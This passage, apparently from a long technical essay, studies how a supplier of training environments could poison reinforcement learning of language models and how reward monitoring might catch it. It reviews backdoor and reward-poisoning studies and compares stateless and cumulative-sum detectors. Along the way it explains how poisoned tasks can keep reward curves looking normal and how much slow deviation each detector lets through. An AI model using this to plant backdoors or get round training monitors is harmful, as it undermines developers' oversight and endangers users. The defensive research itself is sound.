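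| Typical prediction error (standard deviation) | Chance of an alarm at one check | Chance of at least one alarm in 20 checks, if errors were independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 points | 0.3% | 5% |
| 12 points | 5% | 61% |
| 16 points | 13% | 94% |

Errors at successive checks will be closely related, because an environment with a high pass rate at step 200 will probably still have one at step 220. The true risk over a whole run therefore lies between the last two columns. The first row also gives the risk for an honest environment, since honest pass rates have the same spread. A supplier whose prediction errors have a smaller spread would set off fewer alarms than honest environments do.

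The prediction problem helps the developer more when the baseline is narrower. If comparing only similar environments cuts the spread among honest ones to 4 points, alarms start at 12 points from the average. A supplier with a typical prediction error of 12 points then triggers an alarm in 32% of checks.

A narrow baseline is also harder for a supplier to match, because the supplier may never have seen the comparable environments and normally doesn't know how the developer's current model performs on a competitor's tasks. It can learn this from honest deliveries only if the developer sends back results, so a developer who gives suppliers detailed reward curves as feedback also reveals part of its baseline.

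### Traits that spread too fast, or not at all

Models learn to solve hard coding problems slowly, but they presumably learn to write long comments faster. If both start at the same pass rate, the pass rate for the comment-writing trait will likely rise more steeply. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier accepted answers that were only roughly right, and nearly every attempt earned reward by about step 50 of 500.

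Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this timing for several features. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to follow instructions or answer health questions. A second model acted as the judge, and each run added a bonus for one superficial feature. The trained model began to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, between steps 68 and 478. Once exploitation began, the feature usually became at least 40% more frequent within 100 steps. The exception was a strict output format, which the model had difficulty producing even when asked.

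Exploitation began earlier when the feature was more strongly associated with successful answers. Wang and colleagues measured this association with an odds ratio, the odds of the feature appearing in a successful answer divided by the odds of it appearing in an unsuccessful one. Exploitation began at steps 68 and 116 in the two runs with ratios slightly above 1, and at steps 460 and 478 in the two with ratios below 0.6. The trait in the eight-attempt example has an odds ratio of exactly 1, so by this pattern a model would pick it up early. However, six runs with one small model are weak evidence, and the bonus in these runs was added to an honest score instead of replacing it.

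A supplier could look for a trait that is harder to learn, but the model may then learn it too slowly. According to Rad and colleagues, this kind of training can only strengthen what the model already does sometimes. If a trait appears in 1% of attempts, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain it, and the model learns nothing about it from the other groups. The supplier could instead choose an easy trait and reward it less reliably, but Gupta and Joshi note that when the verifier in the arithmetic experiments rewarded a trait only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

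Susceptibility also varies between models. In another experiment in the same review, two of six models started to cheat after learning from examples of which 1.2% contained cheating. Both were Qwen models, while a Llama model of similar size cheated little or not at all. A trait that spreads at a believable speed in the supplier's test model might therefore spread immediately in the developer's model, or not spread at all.

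An unusually steep rise gives the developer good reason to read some attempts, but it doesn't prove tampering, because an accidental leak could have the same effect.

### The cost of matching more statistics

In the example, the supplier can match the pass rate by rewarding the trait and ignoring correctness. If the developer also uses its own problems to test whether the model is getting better at coding, the supplier has to teach some coding as well. It could still reward four attempts out of eight, but three of those four would be correct.

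The table shows the effect on what the model learns. The "push" towards a property is the average advantage of the attempts that have it minus the average advantage of those that don't.

| What the verifier rewards | Pass rate | Push towards correctness | Push towards the trait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The four correct attempts | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Three correct attempts and one wrong one, three of the four with the trait | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
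| The four attempts with the trait | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

Strengthening the push towards the trait weakens the push towards correctness by the same amount. The attacker also has fewer choices about which attempts to reward. When four of eight attempts are correct, only 17 of the 70 ways to reward four attempts include at least three correct ones.

The trade-off is neat because the trait and correctness are unrelated in the example. A supplier who picks a trait that good answers often have gives up less. The developer's coding test may barely constrain a supplier who plants a backdoor, because the test problems don't contain the trigger and the poisoned tasks may be too few to affect the model's general skill. Checking an extra statistic weakens a poison only if the poison would otherwise change that statistic.

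Prediction errors also add up. If a supplier has to match ten unrelated statistics and has a 5% risk of an alarm on each, its risk of at least one alarm is about 40%. For an honest environment with a 0.3% risk on each, it would be about 3%. Checking more statistics therefore gives the developer more false alarms, but it raises the supplier's risk by far more in absolute terms.

### How small a reward change can be

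Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) proved in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* that, for a simple kind of learner, a supplier's tampering is harmless if it stays below a certain limit.

The learner uses Q-learning. It keeps a table with a number, Q, for each action in each situation. Q estimates the total reward that will follow, with each future reward multiplied by γ (between 0 and 1) for every step of delay. The attacker knows the environment, sees the learner's table at every step, and can raise or lower each reward by at most Δ.

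If the attacker always adds Δ, the total over all future steps grows by Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ and so on, which comes to Δ/(1 − γ). Zhang and colleagues proved that no attack can push an entry further than this from its true value in the long run. Now suppose that the best action in some situation is better than the next one by a gap g. To reverse their order, the attacker has to pull one down and push the other up, by g in total. It cannot do so if

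Δ < (1 − γ) g / 2

If Δ is below this limit even for the smallest gap in the environment, the learner learns the correct behaviour despite the attack. If Δ is below a similar limit, based on the largest gap between the best action and the one the attacker wants, the attacker cannot force a complete target policy, which specifies an action for every situation the attacker cares about.

Zhang and colleagues calculated these limits for a toy environment with five positions in a row, where each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward and reaching the goal adds 1. Below Δ = 0.0069, the attack was certain to fail. Above 0.132, an attack that followed a fixed rule was certain to work eventually. The theory doesn't determine what happens between these values, but in experiments attacks worked at 0.1.

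They also compared fixed attacks with adaptive ones, which change the rewards according to what the learner has learned so far. They proved that in grid-shaped environments, the number of steps an adaptive attack needs grows only polynomially with the number of situations, provided the attacker can make changes of any size and wants to control only a few situations. The bound they proved for fixed attacks grows exponentially, but it is an upper limit on the time needed, so it doesn't prove that every fixed attack is slow. In chains of up to 12 positions, however, the time needed by the best fixed attacks they found did grow roughly exponentially.

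Adaptation helped most when the attacker could make large changes. With Δ = 1, the best adaptive attack controlled the toy learner after about 13 steps. With Δ = 0.1, adaptive attacks were no better than fixed ones. An attacker that keeps its changes small to avoid detection may therefore gain little from adapting.

A supplier is closer to the fixed attacker because it delivers a verifier and cannot look inside the model afterwards. But the verifier receives every attempt, which reveals something about the model's progress, and the supplier can adjust when it later corrects the environment. Developers can limit both by preventing verifiers from storing anything between attempts and by inspecting each correction as they would a new delivery.

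### Side effects of a fixed bonus

A backdoor attacker wants the model to do what the attacker chose when the trigger appears and to behave normally otherwise. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) examined a common way to attempt this in game-playing and robotic agents. During training, the attacker inserts the trigger into a share β of the situations, where it gives a fixed bonus c for the action it wants and a penalty of the same size for any other.

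They proved that no choice of c and β works in every environment. Their counterexample has a fast route and a slow route to a finish that is worth c. The slow route takes one step longer, so the agent receives the final reward later, which costs it c(1 − γ) when seen from that point. But the extra step is also an extra chance to meet the trigger and collect the bonus, which is worth βc on average. The agent learns to prefer the slow route if βc > c(1 − γ), which means

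γ > 1 − β

With γ = 0.99, poisoning more than 1% of situations makes the agent dawdle even when no trigger is present, which its owner could notice. The size of the bonus cancels out, so a smaller bonus doesn't solve the problem in this example. In a second counterexample, the agent ignores the trigger when γ is above 1/2, because disobeying once leads to a place where it can collect bonuses forever.

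The proof shows only that a fixed bonus can fail. In one Atari game, an earlier attack with a fixed bonus succeeded 99.8% of the time, and the agent kept 97.7% of its normal score. In a driving task, the same attack succeeded only 57.2% of the time.

Rathbun and colleagues then designed an attack that cancels the side effects by adjusting rewards according to the agent's expected future reward. They proved that the best possible agent trained this way obeys the trigger and otherwise behaves normally, provided the trigger never occurs naturally and the attacker knows the agent's expected rewards exactly. In practice the attack estimates these expected rewards from finished episodes, which requires access to the machine that runs the training, and a supplier doesn't normally have that access. The adjusted rewards can also become very large, and Rathbun and colleagues point out that a search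 for outliers might then expose the attack.

### From toy learners to language models

These theorems concern learners that estimate future rewards step by step. In the coding environments described earlier, the model receives one reward when it stops, and GRPO applies the same advantage to the whole attempt. A model can't collect extra bonuses by taking a longer route, so the condition γ > 1 − β has no direct counterpart there. The condition could matter in environments that give rewards during an attempt.

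The safe limit on Δ doesn't carry over either. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so making every reward in a group a hundred times smaller would leave the advantages almost unchanged. A tiny reward difference can therefore have its full effect on training. A developer can prevent this by accepting only 0 and 1 from the verifier. The smallest possible change is then a complete reversal of one reward, and the theorem doesn't cover how many rewards the supplier has to reverse.

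A table of Q-values also keeps every situation separate, whereas a language model generalises. The models in the arithmetic experiments received reward for a single word and learned a whole style of answering. Generalisation could spread the effect of a small amount of poison far beyond the poisoned tasks, or it could let the many honest tasks in the training mix cancel that effect.

It seems likely that with language models, too, a fixed reward rule gives only crude control over the learner, and an attacker who can watch the learner does better than one who can't. No theorem yet quantifies how crude that control is. Gupta and Joshi call this the largest gap in the field, since the existing analysis of GRPO covers random verifier errors but not errors that a model can learn to exploit.

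## Experiments in which poisoned training looked normal

Several recent experiments address whether someone could poison a language model while its training curves look normal, which the theorems about fixed bonuses and small reward changes don't settle. The most informative is *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, July 2026), because it used GRPO on ordinary maths, science and programming tasks and also looked at the curves.

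### Two hundred poisoned tasks

Guo and colleagues gave their attacker less access than a supplier has. It could only add tasks with correct answers to a training set, and could not change the verifier or the training process. The attacker aimed to plant a jailbreak backdoor, which makes a model answer harmful requests when a trigger is present and refuse them otherwise. It designed the poisoned tasks so that the model earned no reward if it refused a harmful request, even though the verifier scored attempts correctly.

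They added 200 poisoned tasks to each of three training sets: one of 8,000 maths tasks, one of 10,000 programming tasks and one of 13,000 science tasks. The poison made up 1.5% to 2.4% of the data. They trained five models on each mixture, and on the clean tasks alone for comparison. The table averages the results over the three sets. The harm rate is the share of harmful requests that got at least one harmful answer in eight tries, and the task score is the model's accuracy on ordinary benchmarks.

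| Model (parameters) | Harm rate, clean training | Harm rate, poisoned training | Task score, clean training | Task score, poisoned training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 13% | 74% | 46.3 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 15% | 64% | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | 11% | 63% | 52.8 | 52.7 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 26% | 69% | 21.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 11% | 75% | 34.7 | 34.9 |

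The harm rate rose by about 54 percentage points on average. The abstract gives an average of 73%, which doesn't match the paper's detailed results.

Even 54 points somewhat overstates the effect of the training, because the trigger alone raised the harm rate. When Guo and colleagues added it to requests to the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had not been trained on any poisoned tasks, the harm rate across three benchmarks rose from 14% to 23%. After poisoned training it was 65%. The rate is also high partly because a request counts as harmful if any of eight answers is harmful. On the same model, an average score for harmful behaviour rose from 0.05 to 0.35, so a single answer was probably harmful much less than 65% of the time. The effect is still large for 200 tasks.

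Without the trigger, the poisoned models were almost as safe as the clean ones, with safety scores that differed by at most 0.6 points in each of the 15 comparisons. Training without any poison lowered the Llama model's safety score by four to five points, far more than the poisoning changed it. A developer who noticed the drop would have had good reason to blame ordinary training.

The attacker didn't need to know which model it was poisoning. It chose the tasks by testing them on Llama 3 models, and they worked nearly as well on the smallest Qwen model as on Llama 3. They also worked on a sixth model, which has 1.5 billion parameters and reasons at length before answering. Its harm rate rose from about 23% to 84% after maths training. Longer reasoning didn't weaken the trigger's effect, as the harm rate was 83% for the model's shortest answers and 87% for its longest.

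This is encouraging for a supplier that has to test its poison on open models, though all of these models are far smaller than the ones large developers sell. The harm rate fell somewhat with size among the three Qwen models, but three models are too few to extrapolate from.

### The dose did not depend on the size of the training set

About 200 poisoned tasks were enough regardless of the size of the training set, which is one of the paper's more important findings. If this holds more generally, the poison becomes a smaller share of the data as the training set grows but remains just as effective.

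Guo and colleagues tested this only on sets of modest size, and every run went through the data five times. The model therefore trained on each of the 200 poisoned tasks five times, however many clean tasks the set contained. This kept the total constant at about 1,000 visits to poisoned tasks, with eight attempts per visit. A developer that uses each task only once would give the same 200 tasks a fifth of that exposure, and the experiment doesn't show whether that would be enough for the poisoning to work.

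Clean data did not dilute the effect in these runs. Guo and colleagues also trained on the 200 poisoned tasks alone, and in 14 of 15 comparisons the harm rate was slightly higher with the clean tasks mixed in, by 1.5 points on average over all 15. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean data had a much stronger effect when they fine-tuned models on worked examples. In several settings, a small set of poisoned examples failed to produce a backdoor alone but produced a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Their explanation is that poisoned examples alone are consistent with two behaviors, always behaving badly and doing so only when the trigger is present, and the clean examples rule out the first.

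Clarke and colleagues' result means that a developer who tests a delivery by training a small model on it alone and looking for bad behaviour can miss a backdoor that would appear in the full training mix. Mixing the delivery with trusted tasks of the same kind would be safer.

### How little the overall curve could have moved

Guo and colleagues found no significant difference between the poisoned and clean runs in overall reward or in entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are. Simple arithmetic explains a lot of this result, which seems the most damaging to reward monitoring.

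In the maths experiment, 200 of the 8,200 tasks (2.4%) were poisoned. Even if every attempt at a poisoned task failed at the start of training and every one passed at the end, the poison would raise the average reward over all tasks by only 2.4 points. The flat overall curve is therefore weak evidence that the poison was well disguised, since even a conspicuous poison of this size would barely show in it.

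A detector that monitors each environment separately averages over far fewer tasks. The paper doesn't give pass rates for the poisoned tasks, so the table uses an illustrative assumption that they rose 40 points more than those of comparable honest tasks. It shows the effect on the average of a set that contains all 200 poisoned tasks, using the 8-point spread from the simple detector described earlier.

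| Tasks averaged together | Share poisoned | Shift in the average pass rate | z-score of the shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,200 | 2.4% | 1 point | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 8 points | 1 |
| 400 | 50% | 20 points | 2.5 |
| 250 | 80% | 32 points | 4 |

With an alarm at z = 3, the detector would catch only the last of these. Whether it catches the same poison, with the same effect on the model, therefore depends on how many honest tasks are in the average. Guo and colleagues plotted something close to the first row, so their result doesn't show what would happen in the others.

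### The spread of rewards on the poisoned tasks

One curve did change. On the poisoned tasks, the standard deviation of the rewards fell during training while harmful behaviour rose. The reason is easy to see when rewards are 0 or 1, because the standard deviation then depends only on the pass rate p:

standard deviation = √(p (1 − p))

The standard deviation of a pass/fail reward is 0.5 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.4 at 80%, 0.22 at 95%, and zero when every attempt passes or every attempt fails. At the start, the model sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so its rewards varied. As it learned to comply, presumably more attempts passed and the variation shrank.

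The attack needs some initial variation in rewards, because GRPO learns nothing without it. Guo and colleagues picked the tasks whose rewards varied most on their stand-in models. When they skipped this step, the harm rate was about 17 points lower. A poisoned task meant to work well should therefore start with a middling pass rate.

This pattern is also what buyers ask for. An unpoisoned maths problem that the model solves half the time at first and nearly always by the end shows the same fall in spread. Filtering out extreme pass rates doesn't help the defender either, as a study of accidental faults shows. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined SWE-Gym, a set of bug-fixing tasks, and found that 55% of the tasks it judged had a test that rejects correct fixes. A filter based on pass rates kept the errors that affect training. Models trained on audited tasks scored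 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks, whereas filtering the original tasks by pass rate brought no such gain.

The fall in spread is suspicious when it is faster than the model's skill can explain. For example, a group of poisoned maths tasks and a group of trusted ones of the same kind might both start at a pass rate of 50%. If the trusted group reaches 65% by the end of the run and the poisoned group reaches 95%, their spreads end at 0.48 and 0.22. An accidental leak could produce the same gap, but reviewers would still know which attempts to read first.

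For a single task with rewards of 0 and 1, the pass rate determines the spread. Across many tasks, however, the average spread can change while the average pass rate stays the same. If half of an environment's tasks go from a 50% pass rate to 95% and the other half go from 50% to 5%, the average pass rate stays at 50%, but the average spread within tasks falls from 0.5 to 0.22. The average spread would therefore reveal a supplier who matched the average pass rate by making some tasks easier to pass and others harder.

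### Why this needs records for each task

To compute that spread, the developer has to know which task each reward belongs to, because pooling the rewards from all tasks can hide the change. In the last example, half of the pooled rewards are ones and half are zeros both before and after, so their standard deviation stays at 0.5.

Collecting the records takes almost no extra computation or storage. GRPO already computes a mean and a standard deviation for every group of attempts, and the whole maths run produced only about 328,000 individual rewards (8,200 tasks, five passes, and eight attempts per task in each pass). A developer who keeps only the average reward for each environment loses the relevant information.

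The records are noisy, though. If a task's true pass rate is 50%, between two and six of eight attempts will pass about 93% of the time, so the measured pass rate can easily be 25% at one visit and 75% at the next. Five visits are too few to judge a task reliably. Two hundred tasks give 1,600 attempts per pass through the data, which cuts the chance error in their average pass rate to a little over one percentage point.

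To average over the 200 poisoned tasks, the developer has to know which ones they are. Guo and colleagues could plot the spread on those tasks because they had inserted them. A real developer would have to guess at groupings, for instance by supplier, delivery date or similarities in the task text, and look for a group that stands out. The plotted curve shows that the data contained a signal, but not that a developer without the list of poisoned tasks could have found it.

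### Defences that worked on the finished model

Guo and colleagues tested four defences applied after training. Two add protective text to the user's request. The third, CleanGen, compares the model's output with a second model's as the text is generated and replaces suspicious words. The fourth, CROW, retrains the model slightly on clean examples to make its internal processing more consistent. On the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the defences reduced the harm rate from 69% to between 57% and 62%.

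CleanGen and CROW worked much better on a backdoor that Guo and colleagues had planted by supervised fine-tuning, which means training on worked examples. With 200 poisoned examples, the harm rate was 79%, and CleanGen reduced it to 29% and CROW to 24%. Fine-tuning was also easier to notice. It lowered the model's safety score on ordinary requests from 33.6 to 25.5 and its average task performance from 45.6 to 42.7, while reinforcement learning lowered them only to 32.1 and 45.5. But fine-tuning needed only about 50 poisoned examples to match the effect of 200 reinforcement-learning tasks.

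Poisoning through reinforcement learning required a larger dose of poisoned data but left fewer traces in the finished model. None of the four defences used the rewards, so we can't judge reward monitoring from their weak results.

Reading the tasks might have been the best defence. Guo and colleagues concede that their attack needs long instructions as a trigger, whereas a backdoor planted by fine-tuning can use a short one. This makes the trigger easier to detect for anyone looking for it, even when the attacker disguises its style. The researchers also say the method currently works only for general jailbreaks. The poisoned tasks have to contain harmful requests, which look out of place among maths problems, and I expect a simple scan of the task text would find many of them.

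That weakness is specific to this attack, which needed long instructions to steer an honest verifier. A supplier who writes the verifier may not need them. They could use an inconspicuous trait as the trigger and have their own code determine what earns reward. This poison would be harder to find in the task text, but it would leave evidence in the verifier, where the developer can look for it.

### Attacks on game-playing and robotic agents

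Researchers have studied backdoors in reinforcement learning for longer in agents that play games or control machines than in language models. The attacks in this older line of research have gradually come to require less access and rely less on manipulating rewards directly.

Early attacks often gave the agent rewards far larger than the environment normally produces. A developer can stop this by rejecting any reward outside the permitted range. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025) report in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* that the earlier attacks fail under such limits, so they worked on attacks that stay within them. A range check is still worthwhile because it adds almost no overhead and rules out a whole family of attacks, but passing it is only weak evidence that the rewards are clean. If a verifier returns only 0 or 1, every poisoned reward is within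 the range.

In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, the attacker builds the simulator in which the agent trains and changes how the simulated world behaves, but leaves the rewards untouched. The reasoning is that a simulator's maker normally can't see or alter rewards that a customer calculates with its own code. The resulting backdoor makes the agent take the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appears.

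In a coding environment, the equivalent would be a supplier that tampers with the files, tools or error messages the model sees but leaves the verifier intact. An audit of the verifier would find nothing wrong. The reward curve might still change, since the tampering could make tasks easier or harder, but none of the rewards would be false.

*Fox in the Henhouse* (ICML 2026) describes an attacker with even less control. Developers often let an agent practise with or against agents that somebody else has trained. The attacker supplies one of these agents, which makes only legitimate moves but uses them to reward bad habits in the learning agent. The supplied agent has no access to the learning agent's internals, observations or reward calculation.

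By corrupting 3% of the training data in this way, the attacker could trigger the backdoor more than 90% of the time at best, and the victim's performance fell by 80%. The attack is meant to cause this drop when the backdoor is active, so it would not necessarily be visible during training. The language model experiment used a similar percentage, but one figure is a share of tasks and the other is a share of moments of experience.

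Some environments for language models also contain another agent, such as a simulated customer who talks to the model. The supplier of that agent would have roughly the access that *Fox in the Henhouse* assumes. The developer could replace the agent with its own model, which would probably be easier than proving that the supplier's agent is harmless.

None of these three results transfers directly to language models, partly because a game-playing agent may encounter the trigger thousands of times. But the experiments do show that training can be poisoned even when the reward is calculated honestly, and this seems unlikely to depend on the kind of agent.

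### Backdoors planted before reinforcement learning

In the experiments so far, the attack and the rewards belonged to the same stage of training. An attacker could also plant a backdoor earlier and let clean reinforcement learning strengthen it. Zhang (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*.

Zhang first poisoned the worked examples for supervised fine-tuning, so that the model learned to consult an outside tool that the attacker controls. After this stage the backdoor's success rate was only 0% to 0.2%. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training, and between 13% and 30% on new ones, even though nobody had tampered with its tasks, rewards or training software.

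The attacker can make the tool always return correct answers. Consulting it then earns more reward than the model's own attempts, so training strengthens the model's habit of using it. The tool's replies during training could also bias the model, for example toward certain brands, and these biases remained when the model no longer used any tool.

A reward monitor would most likely have recorded a pass rate that rose somewhat faster than usual, because the model was getting correct answers from outside. That is a deviation in principle, but it looks like successful training, and the environments in which it appears are not themselves malicious. Testing the model without the tool would show that its skill had improved less than its rewards. The developer could also record which outside services the model contacts, or block them during training.

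Zhang also tested conventional guard models, which screen inputs and outputs for harmful content, and language models working as auditors. The guard models did not flag the mechanism. The auditors reached a precision of only 4.5%, or about 21 false alarms for every correct one, even after repeated improvements to their instructions.

An auditor can be good at recognizing poison and still have low precision if poison is rare. If one item in 1,000 is poisoned, an auditor that catches 90% of the poisoned items and wrongly flags only 2% of the clean ones has a precision of about 4%. The people who investigate the alarms have the same amount of work whether the low precision comes from rare poison or a poor auditor.

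Reinforcement learning doesn't amplify every backdoor. *Kerkoporta* (2026) planted one in coding agents with 4 and 9 billion parameters, which made them worse at ordinary tasks. A short phase of reinforcement learning restored their performance and left the backdoor's success rate almost unchanged. The results probably differ because Zhang's backdoor earned extra reward during training and this one did not.

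This outcome also helps the attacker, because the clean training removed a warning sign, the loss of ordinary performance. *Kerkoporta* used a very high dose, with half of the examples poisoned, and the backdoor then worked 97% and 91% of the time in Claude Code, a program for running coding agents that was not part of the training. The attacker could also tie a backdoor to one such program, so a developer who tests the model in a different one might never see it.

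In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the attacker poisoned 0.1% of a model's pretraining text. The backdoor persisted through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it did not reduce the model's performance on clean inputs. At 4 billion parameters, the backdoor's success rate was about 92% when the trigger occurred naturally in the user's request, but 10% when a rare trigger was inserted into an unrelated task.

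In this experiment, the amount of poisoned data did matter. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the inserted trigger worked on only 1.4% of requests. This is only loosely comparable to Guo and colleagues' 200 tasks, because the effect of a pretraining document has to survive several later stages of training. Still, the result suggests that a number of poisoned items that is enough at one stage of training won't always be enough at another.

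These experiments mean that a developer who monitors environments can take normal reward statistics as evidence, at most, that an environment is clean, but never that the model is. They also complicate investigations, because if a backdoor becomes active during training in one environment, that environment's supplier may have had nothing to do with it.

### Two meanings of stealth

Most of these papers call an attack stealthy if the model still does its ordinary job well. Guo and colleagues, for instance, compared benchmark scores, safety when the trigger was absent, and the overall training curves. A developer would discard a model that failed this test, so the attack would be useless. But passing it does not show that the attack would evade a detector that compares each environment with a baseline of similar ones.

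An attack can be stealthy in one sense but not the other. If the 200 poisoned tasks are in an environment of 250, the model's benchmark scores may stay normal while the environment is four standard deviations from its baseline. The reverse can also happen, as with the poisoned verifier in the eight-attempt example.

*Backdoors in RLVR* compared whole training mixtures, so it can't show how often a detector would flag poisoned environments. Measuring that would require a baseline built from a collection of honest environments and a detector with a stated false alarm rate. The attacker in the paper chose tasks for their effect on the model and didn't try to make the rewards look normal. The overall curve looked normal because the dose was small. A supplier who tried to avoid detection could probably hide the poisoning better, and a detector designed for the purpose could probably catch more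 of it.

None of the experiments described here appears to have tested a supplier who knows about a per-environment reward detector and adapts to it. The closest is probably *PolicyCleanse* (2022), which searches finished agents in competitive games for actions that trigger a backdoor. Its tests included attackers who adapt to the method, and the paper acknowledges that the method is sensitive to them. It also argues that adapting would be impractical for attackers because it would make the backdoor less effective and less stealthy.

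The second part of this argument is that a supplier can look normal only by weakening its poison. Developers who monitor rewards would like this to be true, but for rewards it is still a conjecture. The 200-task experiment gives some reason to doubt it, because the attacker had a large effect on the model while barely changing the statistics that Guo and colleagues plotted. A fairly inexpensive experiment on small open models could test whether the attacker would face a larger trade-off against a detector that looked at individual environments or tasks.

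## Small deviations and shifting baselines over time

A supplier can evade detection without perfectly normal reward curves if its environment deviates by less than the alarm threshold at every check. These small deviations can add up over a training run. If the developer keeps updating its baseline with new data, the supplier can also slowly change what the detector treats as normal. Both strategies are forms of low-and-slow poisoning. The developer can't prevent the second simply by freezing the baseline, because the usual defence against small deviations depends on keeping it up to date.

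### Adding up small deviations

The simple reward detector described earlier is stateless, so it judges each check alone. An environment could stay 2.9 standard deviations above the baseline at all 20 checks of a run without triggering the alarm, which is set at z = 3.

A stateful detector adds up evidence over time. The standard example is the cumulative sum detector, or CUSUM. It keeps a score S that starts at zero and changes after every check:

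S = max(0, previous S + z − k)

The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. Subtracting the allowance k at every check keeps ordinary small deviations from adding up. The maximum keeps S from falling below zero, so a supplier can't use a long period of good behavior to offset later deviations. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, an environment that stays at z = 1.5 adds 1 to S at each check and triggers an alarm at the sixth.

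Suppose a supplier knows these settings and can control z exactly. Over 100 checks, a stateless threshold of 3 allows 3 × 100 = 300 units of deviation. The cumulative sum allows 5 + 0.5 × 100 = 55 units, because the supplier can use up the limit of 5 only once and the allowance of 0.5 at every check. The supplier can still continue indefinitely at z = 0.5, a sixth of the rate that the stateless detector allows.

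When noise is independent and normally distributed, the cumulative sum doesn't raise far more false alarms than the other detector, so the comparison is meaningful under those conditions. The table gives the average number of checks before each detector raises an alarm when both look only for upward deviations.

| Constant shift added to z | Stateless, alarm above 3 | Cumulative sum, k = 0.5 and h = 5 |
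| --- | --- | --- |
| None (honest environment) | 740 | 940 |
| 0.25 | 340 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 160 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

Noise makes the supplier easier to detect. With a steady shift of 0.5, random upward runs in z push the cumulative sum over its limit after about 38 checks, whereas the same shift without noise would never trigger it. The stateless detector catches large, sudden changes slightly faster, so it makes sense to run both.

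### Measuring what an undetected attacker can do

Attackers can falsify sensor readings in water plants and power grids a little at a time. Detectors in these systems predict each reading from a model of the physical process and test the residual, which is the difference between the prediction and the reading. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) surveys this work and finds that most of it uses stateless tests. It then compares stateless tests with cumulative sums against an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and who adapts whenever the defender changes them.

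Such an attacker never triggers an alarm, so every detector has a detection rate of zero and the rate can't be used to compare them. Urbina and colleagues instead measured undetected impact, the furthest an attacker can push some important quantity per unit of time without triggering an alarm. They plotted it against the average time between false alarms. One detector is better than another if it allows less undetected impact at the same frequency of false alarms.

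They preferred the time between false alarms to a percentage partly because a stateful detector doesn't produce results at fixed intervals. An operator can also judge "one false alarm every three hours" more easily than "0.1% of checks", which could mean one a year or one a minute depending on how often the detector checks.

The first of the three test settings was a room-sized water treatment plant. The attacker reported a water level that rose more slowly than the real one, and the tank overflowed once the gap reached 0.3 metres. In 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes, the stateless test prevented a spill only with thresholds so low that it often raised false alarms. The cumulative sum test could prevent a spill with one false alarm about every 170 minutes.

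For the second setting, Urbina and colleagues recorded more than 200 gigabytes of network traffic at a working American water utility with over 100 controllers. Because they couldn't attack the utility, they calculated what a ten-minute attack could have achieved, and the cumulative sum again left the attacker less room than the stateless test. The third setting was a simulation of a power grid's frequency in which the attacker manipulated the equipment rather than the sensors. The stateless test did better there only when the thresholds were so low that a false alarm came every two or three seconds.

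The cumulative sum did better because the attacker can use up its limit only once. The best attack on it adds one large deviation at the start and can then add only the allowance at each step, whereas the best attack on a stateless test adds the full threshold at every step. Raising the limit h therefore allows the attacker a single extra deviation, while raising a stateless threshold allows one at every step.

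Better predictions also limited attackers. In the power grid simulation, a model that used the control commands reduced the undetected impact about tenfold compared with one that extrapolated from past readings. At the utility, predicting a signal partly from a closely related one left the attacker less room, as long as the attacker controlled only one of the two.

Urbina and colleagues' version of the cumulative sum adds up the absolute size of each residual. With separate sums for upward and downward deviations, an attacker could alternate between z = +5 and z = −5 forever without pushing either sum above a limit of 5. Using absolute sizes prevents this but requires a larger allowance, k. Normal noise has an average absolute size of about 0.8, so with k = 0.5 the score would rise until it triggered an alarm even without an attack.

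### Cumulative sums on reward curves

With 20 checks per run, a cumulative sum would allow a supplier 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 units of deviation per environment, or 0.75 per check. At a spread of 8 percentage points, that is an average of 6 points above the baseline, compared with 24 for the stateless detector. The advantage is smaller than over 100 checks because the supplier can use up the limit of 5 in every new environment. Keeping one score per environment also doesn't detect a supplier who spreads a small deviation over many environments. Detecting that requires pooled tests.

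Applying the sum directly to the simple detector's z-scores would fail, though, because honest environments differ from one another in lasting ways. An honest environment that is a little easier than average might stay at z = 1 for the whole run and trigger an alarm at the eleventh check. About 23% of honest environments would stay above z = 0.75, and all of them would trigger an alarm within 20 checks.

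The developer can avoid this by adding up prediction errors, as the industrial detectors do. It would predict each environment's next pass rate, then divide the error by the usual size of such errors to get z. Because reward curves are hard to predict, the usual error would be large, so the supplier could deviate further without being detected.

Predicting an environment's pass rate from its own recent past can also hide slow poisoning. Suppose the usual error is 2 points, and a poisoned environment's pass rate rises by 1 point more than it should between checks. Each prediction starts from the latest pass rate, which already includes the earlier excess, so the errors average only z = 0.5. After 20 checks the pass rate is 20 points too high, although the average error has never exceeded the allowance. A prediction based on trusted environments of the same kind would reveal the growing gap.

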